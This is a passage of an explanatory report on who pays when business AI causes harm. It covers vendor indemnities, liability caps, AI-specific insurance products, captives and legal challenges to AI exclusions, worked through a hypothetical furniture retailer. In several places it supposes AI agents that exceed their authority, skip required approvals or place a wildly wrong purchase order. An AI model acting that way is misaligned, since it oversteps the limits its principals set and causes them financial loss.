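The last two rows have the same result because a higher cap makes no difference once the vendor runs out of money. Tansley should therefore check the vendor's accounts and insurance before giving up anything for a higher cap.

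These figures are upper limits. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" or "consequential" losses, and a vendor may argue that this exclusion covers the damages Tansley owes to an injured customer. Most caps also apply to all claims combined, so any recovery for a second injury in the same year would come out of the same $1 million. If the cap includes legal fees and Tansley spends $300,000 on its defence, its total loss rises to $2.3 million, but the most it can recover stays the same.

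### What OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise

The large AI companies do offer business customers one valuable indemnity, against claims that the AI infringed someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend it to the output of ChatGPT Enterprise and of the API that businesses use to build their own products. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover paid use of its models, their training data and their output. Microsoft calls its version the Customer Copyright Commitment. Google Cloud offers separate indemnities for its training data and for generated output. Law Insider, a clause database, reproduces some of Google's conditions in its *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

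| Vendor | Some claims the indemnity leaves out | General liability cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trademark claims over business use of output; output that the customer modified; claims where the customer ignored safety features | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic | Trademark claims over business use of output; output that the customer modified; patented inventions in the output | Fees in the previous 12 months |
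| Microsoft | Trademark claims over business use of output; claims where the customer disabled content filters | Set in the customer's licensing agreement |
| Google | Trademark claims over business use of output; free or credit-funded use; use after a notice of infringement | 12 months of fees |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not apply their caps to these indemnities, so a customer facing a large copyright claim could recover far more than a year's fees. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, found the same exceptions in a version of OpenAI's terms dated January 2026. The Google figure in the table also comes from ConductAtlas.

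The four companies' indemnities probably would not cover the copied slogan, even though it is the only one of Tansley's five claims that seems to belong under an intellectual property indemnity. Copyright rarely protects a phrase that short, so the rival would probably sue under trademark law, and all four companies exclude trademark claims. Tansley's marketing assistant had also used a public tool without permission. If the tool was free, Anthropic's and Google's indemnities would not have applied even to a copyright claim.

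A business that builds its own chatbot may have to do more to qualify for indemnity. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires customers of its Azure OpenAI service to instruct the model to avoid infringing copyright and to test whether it reproduces other people's material. They must keep the test report and, if they ask Microsoft to defend a claim, prove that they met the requirements. These rules don't apply to Microsoft's Copilot assistants with fixed safety systems. The April version of Google's list of covered products includes only the generally available versions of models such as Gemini (Google Cloud, 2026), so a business testing a preview version would have no indemnity for it.

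The customer bears the losses from other harms, or the vendor covers them only up to the liability cap. CSIS lists wrongful death, bodily injury, discrimination, defamation, fraud and the actions of AI agents among these harms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) says that standard indemnities in other technology contracts do not typically cover an agent's actions either, and that many contracts exclude the kinds of loss a faulty agent is most likely to cause. OpenAI's November terms make customers responsible for the actions of its personal agents, including any purchases.

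In March 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re published a study of AI liability with MIT and Testudo. The study, as quoted by CSIS, found that AI vendor contracts leave the businesses that use the AI "shouldering most of the liability". Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reported the same conclusion. Testudo sells insurance, so it gains if businesses feel exposed, but the vendors' own terms support the finding. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* also reports that the AI contracts it studied favour vendors, though it suggests this may not last as regulated industries come to depend on AI.

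### When the customer indemnifies the vendor

Customers may also have to indemnify vendors, and these indemnities can be broader. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer must indemnify OpenAI against claims related to any application the customer builds with its services, and the cap doesn't apply. Suppose Tansley had built its chatbot on OpenAI's API and the injured customer sued both companies. OpenAI could ask Tansley to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees without limit, but would owe Tansley at most a year's payments for the same injury unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or worse.

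Anthropic's version is narrower. It covers claims related to the data a customer enters and to uses that Anthropic prohibits, so it usually wouldn't cover claims about ordinary customer service unless they concerned something the customer or its users had entered.

Microsoft requires customers to indemnify it, without any limit, for claims arising from what it calls high-risk use, meaning any use in which an error could result in death, serious injury, or physical or environmental damage. This applies even if the claim is that Microsoft was negligent. The rule could affect a furniture shop like Tansley, because a tall bookcase can kill a child if it falls, and Microsoft could argue that advice on whether to fix one to the wall is a high-risk use. Tansley can reduce the danger, to shoppers and to itself, by having the chatbot quote the printed instructions in answer to every safety question.

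ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* reports that by October 2026 Google had also tightened its rules on AI agents, expressly prohibiting customers from using them for high-risk activities. A customer that breaks such a rule may lose protection it thought it had.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Who pays for a discriminatory hiring tool depends first on whom the applicant sues. Derek Mobley says Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. He sued Workday, not the employers that used the software. CSIS presents the case as a test of what happens when the named defendant is the business using AI rather than the developer of the model. Policyholder Pulse, citing a ruling of 6 March 2026, lists Workday as the defendant. CSIS may see Workday as a business using AI because it doesn't develop frontier models, but to an employer buying hiring software,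 Workday is the vendor.

In July 2024 the federal court in California let the case continue on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of the job of rejecting applicants to its software. In May 2025 it let Mobley pursue the age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither decision settled whether the software discriminates, and the court was still ruling on the case in March 2026.

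Under the agent theory, Tansley's rejected applicant could sue Tansley, the vendor or both, because an employer generally remains responsible for what its agent does. PLUS (2026), a professional liability insurance association, describes another case, *Huskey*, in which the plaintiffs sued an insurer over its use of platforms that other companies had developed.

Tansley could benefit if the applicant also sued its vendor, because the applicant could collect directly from the vendor. The cap in Tansley's contract would not limit that amount, since the applicant never agreed to it. But the cap would apply if Tansley had to pay the applicant and then sought reimbursement from the vendor. If the contract required Tansley to indemnify the vendor, Tansley might end up paying the vendor's share too.

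PLUS also raises the question of whether courts will let a business shift its liability for discrimination by contract. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that an employer liable for sex discrimination in pay had no right under federal law to make the unions that had agreed to the pay share the cost. A contractual indemnity might provide that right, but courts have not always enforced one. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer recover all its losses from an architect over flats that disabled people could not use. In 2017 another allowed Los Angeles to pursue a contractor for losses caused by the contractor's own failures. Both appeals cases were about buildings, and a court might treat hiring software differently, but they suggest that an indemnity is more likely to survive if it covers only the vendor's share of the fault. Tansley should ask for that kind of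 indemnity and keep checking the tool's results itself.

### When the vendor's insurance fails

Honigman's *AI Insurance Gap* asks what an indemnity is worth if the vendor lacks adequate insurance to back it. OpenAI reportedly had $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds in its copyright settlement. Companies like these could pay Tansley for a $2 million claim, but under their contracts they don't have to. A small chatbot vendor may agree to a much better contract and then have no money when the claim arrives.

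Suppose the small vendor promises to indemnify Tansley for injuries up to $1 million, and its CGL policy then renews with CG 40 47, ISO's generative AI exclusion. The vendor's technology E&O policy may have no AI exclusion, but it probably doesn't cover bodily injury, so the vendor probably has no policy that would pay the $1 million. Making Tansley an additional insured on the CGL policy wouldn't help, because CG 40 47 would apply to Tansley too.

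For claims over financial losses, the danger is a Berkley-style exclusion in the vendor's E&O policy, since Berkley's wording applies to developing AI as well as using it. Policyholder Pulse suggests that a technology company could challenge an exclusion that removes cover for its main business, because the exclusion would make the policy nearly worthless. An AI vendor could make that argument more convincingly than a furniture shop. Even so, Tansley might have to pay its own claimant long before the vendor's dispute with its insurer ended.

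A vendor can lack coverage even if its policy has no AI exclusion. Many policies exclude liability that a business accepted in a contract and would not otherwise have had. CGL policies commonly make an exception for certain contracts in which one business takes on another's liability for injuries, but E&O policies are often stricter. The vendor's insurer may therefore refuse to pay an unusually generous indemnity.

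Tansley's contract could require the vendor to carry specified cover without an AI exclusion, show Tansley the full policies every year and report any exclusion added at renewal. A single check at signing would miss later changes. The vendor should also keep any claims-made cover for some years after the contract ends, in case a claim arrives late. If the vendor breaks these terms, Tansley will usually do better to stop using the chatbot immediately than to wait and sue a company with no assets.

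### Promises to Tansley's own customers

The same problem arises when Tansley is the supplier. Suppose a hotel chain hires Tansley to furnish its rooms and asks for an indemnity against any loss caused by Tansley's use of AI. An AI tool misreads the room plans, Tansley delivers 300 wardrobes that don't fit, and the chain claims $500,000 for the delay. Tansley's AI vendor owes Tansley at most $60,000. If Tansley's E&O insurer refuses to pay because Tansley accepted the liability by contract, Tansley must pay at least $440,000 itself.

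Without the indemnity, the chain would probably have had to show that Tansley was careless or broke the contract in some other way. Tansley could therefore offer to indemnify the chain only for losses caused by Tansley's negligence, up to an amount its insurance covers. Sales staff may object that the chain will go elsewhere, but they should at least know that the company might have to pay for a broader indemnity with its own money.

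Tansley can make the same mistake in its advertising. Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on its models' factual statements without checking them. A shop that advertised "guaranteed accurate" answers from one of those models would be contradicting the warning it has to give shoppers.

### Who can negotiate

Large companies usually get better terms from suppliers, but AI may be an exception. CSIS says that large businesses routinely report accepting terms from frontier AI companies that they would refuse from other vendors, because there are only a few such companies and the alternative is to do without. It gives no figures, and negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so some large customers may have done better than the published terms suggest. A big buyer can also compare sellers of the same model, since OpenAI's models, for example, are available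 from both OpenAI and Microsoft under different contracts.

Small businesses usually accept the vendor's terms as offered. CSIS cites a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that most businesses in the United Kingdom face standard clauses that shift liability away from large AI vendors. A shop paying $20 a month won't get those clauses changed. It can still limit its risk by using a paid business product instead of a free one, leaving the safety filters on and not letting the AI give safety advice.

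Buyers of specialist tools have the best chance of shifting risk to their vendors. Dozens of companies may sell chatbots to retailers, and a contract worth $60,000 a year could matter to any of them. But many of these vendors build on a frontier model and face the same caps from its developer. If Tansley's vendor pays a developer $500,000 a year, it can usually recover no more than that from the developer for all its customers' injury claims combined. A vendor that grants a $1 million cap to each of 50 retailers takes on up to $50 million of risk, most of which it cannot pass on.

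Tansley is more likely to persuade such a vendor by arguing from control than by demanding that it pay for everything. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) recommends defining the intended use and each party's safeguards, then allocating liability to whoever controlled the conduct that caused the loss. It warns that a vendor responsible for every consequence becomes an insurer of decisions it cannot control. The vendor could accept liability if the chatbot contradicts the assembly instructions Tansley supplied, and Tansley could accept it if the instructions were wrong. The rule works less well when both are at fault, such as when the chatbot gives bad advice about a bookcase that was already unstable. The contract should specify how to divide the loss in that case and require the vendor to keep records of the chatbot's answers.

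Tansley can also work out whether a better contract is worth its price. Suppose a rival vendor offers the $1 million cap but charges $75,000 a year instead of $60,000. Tansley would pay an extra $15,000 a year to be able to recover up to $940,000 more. If it has no other cover for the claim and the vendor can pay, the more expensive contract is worth the money on average when the chance of a claim of at least $1 million exceeds about 1.6 per cent a year. The extra $15,000 may be a fair price for a chain with 40 shops and a chatbot that gives safety advice, though AI-specific insurance might provide the same protection for less.

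A business should save a copy of the terms it agrees to. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Microsoft generally keeps the terms that applied when a subscription began or renewed, but new features can come with new terms. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists a 15 November revision to its rules on AI output, so two customers using the same Microsoft product in December could be subject to different terms.

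## Buying AI-specific cover or keeping the risk

If Tansley Home cannot get an AI exclusion removed and its vendors won't bear the loss, it can buy insurance written for AI or pay the claims itself. Insurers sold several products as AI insurance in 2026, and these differ most in their trigger, the event that makes the policy pay. An endorsement can confirm that an existing policy still pays when AI contributed to a loss. A standalone liability policy pays when someone makes a claim against the business over its AI. A performance policy pays when a model makes more errors than the policy allows, even if nobody sues.

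### Adding AI to an existing policy

In June, the insurer CFC (2026) announced explicit AI wording for seven of its policies, including professional liability, technology E&O, media and management liability. The wording deals with invented answers, AI-generated content and model drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change. A practical advantage of covering employees' and chatbots' mistakes under one policy is that nobody has to decide which of them made the mistake.

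CFC's seven policies do not include general liability, so the new wording would not restore the cover Tansley lost for the bookcase injury. CFC also made the changes in stages. It says it changed the media policy on 30 July, so a customer that renewed earlier that month may still have the old wording.

An older endorsement from AXA XL (2024) is for companies that develop their own generative AI. It extends a cyber policy to cover data poisoning, careless use of training material without permission, and liability under the European Union's AI Act. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* noted that the endorsement did not cover risks from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. Tansley has built a forecasting system but no generative model, so the endorsement would not help it.

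The closest match for what CG 40 47 excludes comes from HSB, a specialty insurer owned by the reinsurer Munich Re. In March 2026 HSB introduced cover for small and medium-sized businesses against injury, property damage and advertising claims that result from their use of AI. HSB sells it only through other insurers, which add it to their own customers' policies once regulators approve it. An insurer that works with HSB could therefore attach CG 40 47 to a shop's policy and sell the shop the missing cover as an extra.

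HSB's examples closely resemble those in Tansley's audit. In one, an employee of an appliance retailer uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, which then leaks. In another, an AI-controlled air conditioning system leaves water on a floor and someone slips. HSB's website also describes a cleaning robot that runs into a customer. The air conditioning and the robot probably don't use generative AI, so a CGL policy with ISO's exclusion would probably pay for those injuries anyway. A shop that buys HSB's cover may therefore be paying twice for some of the same protection, although it also avoids an argument about whether the robot's software was generative. Tansley might be too big to qualify. HSB's survey of smaller businesses counted those with up to 500 employees, and a chain of 40 shops could easily have more.

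### Policies that pay when someone sues

Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes a standalone policy for companies that build or use AI, including AI tools they bought. Armilla sells the policy on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It covers claims over a model's errors, its output, an agent's mistakes, leaked private data and damaged property, as well as some regulatory investigations. In one of Armilla's examples, a retailer's chatbot quotes refund terms that the retailer doesn't offer, and customers bring a class action for the refunds. The policy pays the settlement and agreed defence costs, above a deductible. Tansley's errors and omissions (E&O) policy might not cover such a claim.

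Testudo, which also sells on behalf of Lloyd's underwriters, designed its policy to address the gap in general liability cover. Before the launch, Independent Agent reported that the policy would cover financial loss from AI errors, intellectual property infringement and defamation, bodily injury, property damage, and unintended disclosure of data. Testudo wanted customers that use generative AI from a vendor. It would not yet insure companies that sell generative AI, or vendors that modify a model to create their own product.

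The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company mainly insures AI vendors. Its policies depend on the AIUC-1 certificate, which has 51 requirements, according to ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1?* ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, was the first to insure its voice agents this way, after 5,835 technical tests. A retailer may benefit indirectly, because an insured vendor is more likely to be able to pay what it owes. A retailer that builds an agent on ElevenLabs' platform can also seek its own certificate. An ElevenLabs customer obtained one in four weeks for an agent that answers property enquiries.

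A newer product covers both liability and the policyholder's own losses. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported that Cowbell, an insurer for smaller firms, would start selling it on 1 January 2027, too late for 2026 renewals. It applies after an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output. Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026) describes a Cowbell scenario in which an accounts agent misreads approvals and pays for cancelled orders, and some of the money can't be recovered because a supplier later goes into liquidation.

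Tansley's purchasing agent, which ordered 40,000 wardrobes instead of 400, is a harder case. If the agent skipped a required approval, the order would probably be an AI Incident. If the agent had authority to place the order, Tansley would have to argue that the quantity was an inaccurate output. Either way, the insurer could reply that Tansley received the wardrobes it paid for and should sell them.

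### Policies that pay when a model underperforms

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI since 2018. Its aiSure product covers the guarantees that vendors give customers, and covers companies that use AI against lost revenue, interrupted business and legal damages from AI errors. Its aiSelf product is for users of AI systems, whether they built or bought them. The insurer Mosaic sells a version of aiSure that pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

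Suppose Tansley buys an AI tool that decides 100,000 refund requests a year. The tool got 2 per cent of decisions wrong in testing, and an error costs Tansley $40 on average. A performance policy might set the agreed error rate at 3 per cent and pay Tansley $40 for each error above that rate.

| Error rate over the year | Errors | Total cost | Policy pays | Tansley bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
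| 3% | 3,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $120,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | $200,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 10% | 10,000 | $400,000 | $280,000 | $120,000 |

Tansley bears at most $120,000, unless the payment reaches the policy's limit. It can claim without proving negligence or waiting for a lawsuit, but it must agree with the insurer on how to count errors. If the true error rate is 3 per cent, a random sample of 1,000 decisions will often show anything from 2 to 4 per cent by chance. The policy might then pay out because of sampling error, or fail to pay when accuracy has really declined. Checking more decisions reduces this problem but costs more.

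Munich Re says this insurance suits frequent, small errors that add up. It is a poor fit for the customer's $2 million bookcase claim, because a chatbot that gives one dangerous answer in 100,000 would meet almost any accuracy target. A policy that pays only when the chatbot misses its target would pay nothing towards that claim.

### Limits, eligibility and prices

Testudo's limit has risen from $8.5 million at launch (Insurance Insider US, *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*) to $9.25 million, according to Atrium, one of the policy's underwriters. At its launch in July 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offered policies covering losses of up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). Mosaic's version of aiSure has a limit of 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic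 and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*).

| Product | Main trigger | Published limit | Open to a business that only uses someone else's model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC wording | A loss the existing policy covers | None | Yes, if it buys one of the seven policies |
| AXA XL endorsement | Three risks of developing generative AI | None | No |
| HSB | Injury, damage or advertising claim | None | Yes, through a partner insurer |
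| Armilla | Claim over an AI failure | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | Yes |
| Testudo | Claim over generative AI output | $9.25 million | Yes |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses from a certified AI system | $50 million (July 2025) | Mainly for vendors |
| Munich Re aiSure | Agreed performance failure | None; 15 million through Mosaic | Yes from Munich Re; Mosaic's version is mainly for vendors |
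| Cowbell | "AI Incident" | None | Yes, if it uses AI agents (from January 2027) |

CSIS calls these products "boutique" because the highest limits, $25 million to $50 million, are small beside litigation that runs into billions. That is a serious problem for an AI developer facing a mass copyright claim, but it matters much less to a furniture retailer with a $2 million injury claim, for which any of the published limits would be enough. A retailer has more reason to look closely at Armilla's $5 million limit per model. If the chatbot and the tool that drafts cleaning rotas run on the same language model, Tansley needs to know whether they share one limit or have one each.

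None of these insurers' product pages gives a premium. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026), a reporter for S&P Global, that Testudo could quote a price within an hour based on who provides the model, how it is used and the type of business. Armilla bases its price partly on a technical review of each system, and Cowbell asks how a business monitors its AI, what authority the AI has and who governs it. A quick quote saves a small firm trouble, but it relies on a few broad facts, so Tansley may not get a lower price for testing its chatbot every week. It might get one after a longer review, if it passes.

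Armilla offers its policy only through surplus lines brokers, and Cowbell also plans to sell outside the admitted market, so state guaranty funds usually wouldn't protect their customers.

### What to check before buying

Tansley should first check whether a policy covers bodily injury, a core part of CGL cover that CG 40 47 removes. HSB and Testudo list it explicitly. Armilla (2026) said in January that its policy now included traditional general liability coverages, but its product page lists property damage and not bodily injury. Tansley should ask to see the bodily injury clause in the policy itself before it pays.

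Defence costs appear to reduce the limit in Armilla's refund example, which covers them "within the limit". Chubb expects AI to make some claims more expensive to defend, partly because it is harder to explain why a system acted as it did.

An insurer that sells AI policies to thousands of users of one model takes on the same shared risk that led other insurers to exclude AI. It may protect itself by excluding widespread events or setting a lower limit for them, as some cyber insurers do. If a faulty model gave the same dangerous advice at 500 retailers, including Tansley, a broad exclusion for widespread events could leave Tansley without cover even for a claim over one broken wrist. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too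 big*.

Even when the wording fits, the policies' dates can leave a gap in cover. Testudo's policy is claims-made, while cover under the CGL policy it supplements usually depends on when the injury happened. Suppose Tansley's CGL policy renews with CG 40 47 on 1 July 2026, and Tansley buys a claims-made AI policy on 1 October with a retroactive date of the same day. The AI policy covers only events after that date. If the bookcase falls in August and the customer sues in February, neither policy pays.

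Moving the retroactive date back to 1 July might not be enough, because the chatbot could have given its advice in May, and the event under the policy might be the advice rather than the fall. Tansley should ask for cover with no retroactive date, or with one that goes back to the chatbot's first day. It should also plan for the end of the policy, because an injured customer may wait two years to sue. A business that stops using its chatbot and cancels its AI policy will need to pay for extra time to report claims.

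Finally, the new policy has to cover what the exclusion removed. If the exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and the new policy pays only for those "caused by" it, neither policy may cover claims with a weak link to AI. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* tells vendors to ask whether their policy defines how to decide what AI caused, or lets the insurer decide after a loss. Armilla has tried to solve part of this problem in advance by pairing its policy with a cyber and technology E&O policy from the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, with agreed rules for dividing losses, but the pairing does not include a CGL policy.

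Businesses should keep their ordinary policies too. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025), lawyers for policyholders, argued that a lawsuit over a chatbot is much like any other claim about a defective product, and that traditional insurance can be an "important first line of defense". They wrote before the ISO exclusions took effect, but their argument still holds for any policy without such an exclusion.

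### Testudo's cover and Tansley's five claims

Testudo's policy is the natural one to test because Tansley uses vendors' generative AI and has lost its cover for injuries. The test relies on the five covers Independent Agent listed, so an actual policy's wording could change the results.

The policy should pay for the bookcase injury, since the customer relied on an AI-generated answer. It should also pay for the copied slogan. For that claim, it might improve on the cover Tansley lost, because the standard CGL policy excludes trademark infringement and Testudo's list of covered claims includes it.

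The rejected applicant's claim may not be covered. American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reported that Testudo would cover discrimination lawsuits, but none of the five covers mentions them, and a tool that only scores applicants may not be generative AI. Tansley would do better to protect its EPLI policy. None of the five covers fits the shareholders' claim, so Tansley still needs D&O insurance for it.

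Both insurers could refuse the wet-floor claim. Suppose the AI tool left a gap in the cleaning rota, and the CGL insurer refuses to pay because the injury arose out of generative AI. Testudo's policy covers injuries that result from "reliance on, or interaction with" AI output, and its underwriters could say that the shopper did neither. Tansley would have a good argument that the manager relied on the rota and that the clause doesn't require the injured person to have done so, but would be in dispute with both insurers at once.

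If the cleaner was simply late back from lunch, the CGL insurer ought to pay. But if it refused, Testudo's underwriters would also have good reason to refuse, because AI did not cause the fall. Tansley could avoid this by asking for a clause covering any claim the CGL insurer refuses under CG 40 47.

### Difference-in-conditions cover and captives

A clause like that is a form of difference-in-conditions cover, which pays where another policy's terms do not. The gap in the other policy triggers it, so it needs no definition of AI of its own. Fenwick suggests wording it to pay when an AI exclusion, a narrow definition or a small sublimit leaves the business without enough cover.

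Suppose Tansley has a $1 million CGL policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion, and $5 million of difference-in-conditions cover with a $50,000 deductible. The CGL insurer pays nothing for the bookcase, so the difference-in-conditions policy pays $1.95 million of the $2 million claim. An ordinary excess policy would usually pay only the part of a claim above $1 million, and would often repeat the exclusion. It is hard to find an insurer that will promise to pay whatever another insurer refuses. The new insurer will want to limit the promise to named exclusions, and may require Tansley to challenge a doubtful refusal first.

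If no commercial insurer will write such cover, a large company can get it from a captive, which is an insurer the company owns. Tansley would pay its captive a premium, and the captive would pay Tansley's claims under wording that Tansley largely chose. Fenwick also describes captives that pay the deductible on a commercial policy or cover a layer of losses between two policies.

A business that insures itself through a captive still bears the risk. Suppose Tansley puts in $500,000 of capital and pays $100,000 a year in premiums. After three years without a claim, and ignoring running costs, the captive has $800,000. A $2 million claim would leave it $1.2 million short, and Tansley would have to pay the rest unless the captive had bought reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and may also exclude AI.

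Captives also need a licence, a manager, an actuary and an annual audit. If these cost $100,000 a year, setting one up for AI claims that average $20,000 would be foolish. A group that already has a captive for its workers' injuries or its vehicles can add AI for much less. Some companies also hope for a tax advantage. A business generally can't deduct money it sets aside for future claims, but it may be able to deduct premiums paid to a captive. This applies only if the arrangement is genuine insurance that spreads risk, and a captive that insures only its owner's chatbot would be unlikely to meet that test.

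### When keeping the risk is cheaper

The simplest alternative is self-insurance, in which the business pays claims from its own money. It is usually cheaper on average, because a premium has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit as well as the claims. Whether it is sensible depends on how large a loss the business can survive.

The figures below are invented, since insurers publish no prices. They assume that the premium is twice the average cost of claims.

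| | Tansley | A single shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $2 million claim in a year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Average cost of claims a year | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Premium a year | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Largest loss it could survive | $10 million | $200,000 |

Tansley saves an average of $20,000 a year by keeping the risk. Over ten years it has about a 90 per cent chance of no claim, in which case it saves $400,000 in premiums. If there is a claim, it pays at least $2 million, which would hurt but would not close the business. The shop saves only $2,000 a year on average by keeping the risk, and one claim would be ten times what it could pay. Insurance is therefore worth more to the shop than its average return. It also protects an injured customer, who might otherwise collect only $200,000 of a $2 million award.

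Tansley's answer depends heavily on the 1 per cent chance of a claim, which is a guess. At the same premium, insurance is cheaper on average once that chance exceeds 2 per cent. There have been so few AI claims that neither Tansley nor its insurer can be confident whether the true figure is above or below 2 per cent. Without insurance, Tansley would also have to pay for its own lawyers, even in cases it wins, and the table leaves out that cost. A vendor's indemnity would reduce the amount at risk if the vendor could pay.

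A large business can pay small claims itself and insure against large ones. If the chatbot causes ten disputes a year at $5,000 each, Tansley can budget $50,000 for them. An insurer with the same markup would charge $100,000 to cover them. With a $100,000 deductible on each claim, Tansley would still pay for those disputes itself, and the premium for the $2 million claim would fall only from $40,000 to $38,000.

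The shop has fewer options. A $4,000 premium for AI alone would be more than the $3,000 it pays for its whole packaged policy, and it cannot afford its own captive. It could join other shops in a group captive, which many small firms use for ordinary risks. But if 100 member shops all use the same chatbot, one fault could produce claims against all of them in the same month, when the captive has collected enough premiums to pay only one or two claims. For many small shops, the cheapest protection will be to keep the chatbot away from safety questions.

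## Contesting a refusal to pay

A business that accepted an AI exclusion at renewal can still dispute how its insurer applies it. Lawyers for policyholders offer four main arguments, all drawn from disputes over other exclusions. As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on an AI exclusion. ISO's forms took effect only in January, and a judge will consider one only after someone is injured and makes a claim, the insurer refuses to pay, and the business and its insurer go to court.

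Courts have disagreed about comparable exclusions for pollution, biometric data and electronic data. Each state has its own insurance contract law, so the same words can have different effects in Florida and Illinois. Suppose Tansley Home's CGL policy contains CG 40 47, and the insurer has refused to pay the claims of the shopper who slipped on the wet floor and the customer who relied on the chatbot's advice about her bookcase. CG 40 47 excludes injuries "arising out of" generative AI.

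### Reading an exclusion narrowly

Courts expect an insurer to state clearly what it will not cover, because the insurer writes the policy. If an exclusion has more than one reasonable meaning, courts generally choose the one that favours the policyholder. Tansley would therefore try to show that "arising out of" generative AI is unclear when applied to its claim. Jones Day expects businesses to rely on these rules, and on the rule that words are read as an ordinary person would understand them. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts have found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct.

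Insurers usually accept the rules but argue that the wording is clear. A phrase can be broad without being ambiguous, and many courts read "arising out of" broadly even in an exclusion. Crawford (2026), a lawyer who represents policyholders, concedes in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* that claims with only a tangential link to generative AI could fall within ISO's exclusion forms.

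Home Depot, a much larger retailer than Tansley, lost a case on this point. Hackers had stolen the payment card details of tens of millions of its customers. Banks sued over the cost of replacing the cards and the income they lost when customers used their cards less, and Home Depot settled for about $170 million. Its cyber insurers paid their full $100 million. Home Depot then claimed on its CGL policies, which excluded damages "arising out of" the loss of use of electronic data.

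A federal appeals court applying Georgia law ruled for the insurers in *Home Depot, Inc., et al. v. Steadfast Ins. Co., et al* (Judge Thapar, 2025). Home Depot had argued that the theft made the card data more accessible, so nobody had lost the use of it. The court replied that card data is useful only if it allows secure payments. Under Georgia law, a loss "arises out of" an excluded event if it would not have happened without that event, and the banks would not have replaced the cards without the breach. The court acknowledged that Georgia courts read exclusions narrowly, but found this one unambiguous.

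Under the same test, the shopper's case depends on why the floor was wet. If the cleaner came back late from lunch, the floor would have been wet whoever wrote the rota, and Tansley should win. If the AI tool left a gap in the rota, the insurer would have to show that a manager working without AI would have filled it. Old rotas with the same gap would be good evidence for Tansley.

The chatbot claim would probably fail under this test, since the customer would probably have fixed the bookcase to the wall if the chatbot had told her to. Tansley would have a better chance in a state that considers each cause separately. In *State Farm v. Partridge* (1973), a man had filed down the trigger of his pistol, which went off when he drove over a bump, wounding his passenger. His home insurance excluded injuries arising out of the use of a vehicle. The California Supreme Court held that the policy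 covered the injury because the altered trigger was a cause independent of the vehicle.

By this reasoning, the unstable bookcase and its missing warning label are causes unrelated to AI. The insurer might reply that the causes were not independent, because the chatbot's advice concerned the same instability. But the filed trigger also did no harm until the car hit a bump, so Tansley would have a reasonable argument in California.

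### The absolute pollution exclusion

Berkley calls its AI exclusion "absolute", a word long associated with a pollution exclusion that insurers began adding to CGL policies in the 1980s. That exclusion defines a pollutant as almost any "irritant or contaminant", so read literally, it could apply to a claim by a shopper who breathed in fumes from a cleaning product.

The Illinois Supreme Court declined to read a pollution exclusion literally in *American States v. Koloms* (1997). A furnace had leaked carbon monoxide in a commercial building and made people who worked there ill. The court found that insurers had introduced the exclusion mainly to avoid the enormous cost of environmental damage, so it limited the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution. The insurer therefore could not use it to refuse the claim.

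A year later the Florida Supreme Court took the opposite approach in *Deni Associates v. State Farm* (1998). Ammonia had spilled from a blueprint machine in an office building. The court found the exclusion clear, applied it as written, and declined to consider what cover a business might reasonably have expected.

A court following *Koloms* would ask which risks the AI exclusions were meant to remove. Insurance Journal quotes Joe Lam of Verisk saying the technology will introduce exposures "that were never contemplated before". Shoppers slipped on wet floors before AI, so Tansley could argue that the exclusion was never meant to cover those accidents. The argument is much weaker for the chatbot, because software that gives safety advice to thousands of customers is the kind of new exposure Lam describes. A Florida court would be more likely to look only at the exclusion's wording.

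### When an exclusion swallows the cover

Courts try to give effect to every part of a policy, including the promise to pay. If an exclusion, read literally, would take back what the policy promises elsewhere, policyholders argue that the court should read it more narrowly or refuse to enforce it. Lawyers say such an exclusion "swallows" the cover and makes it "illusory", meaning the policy appears to provide cover but doesn't.

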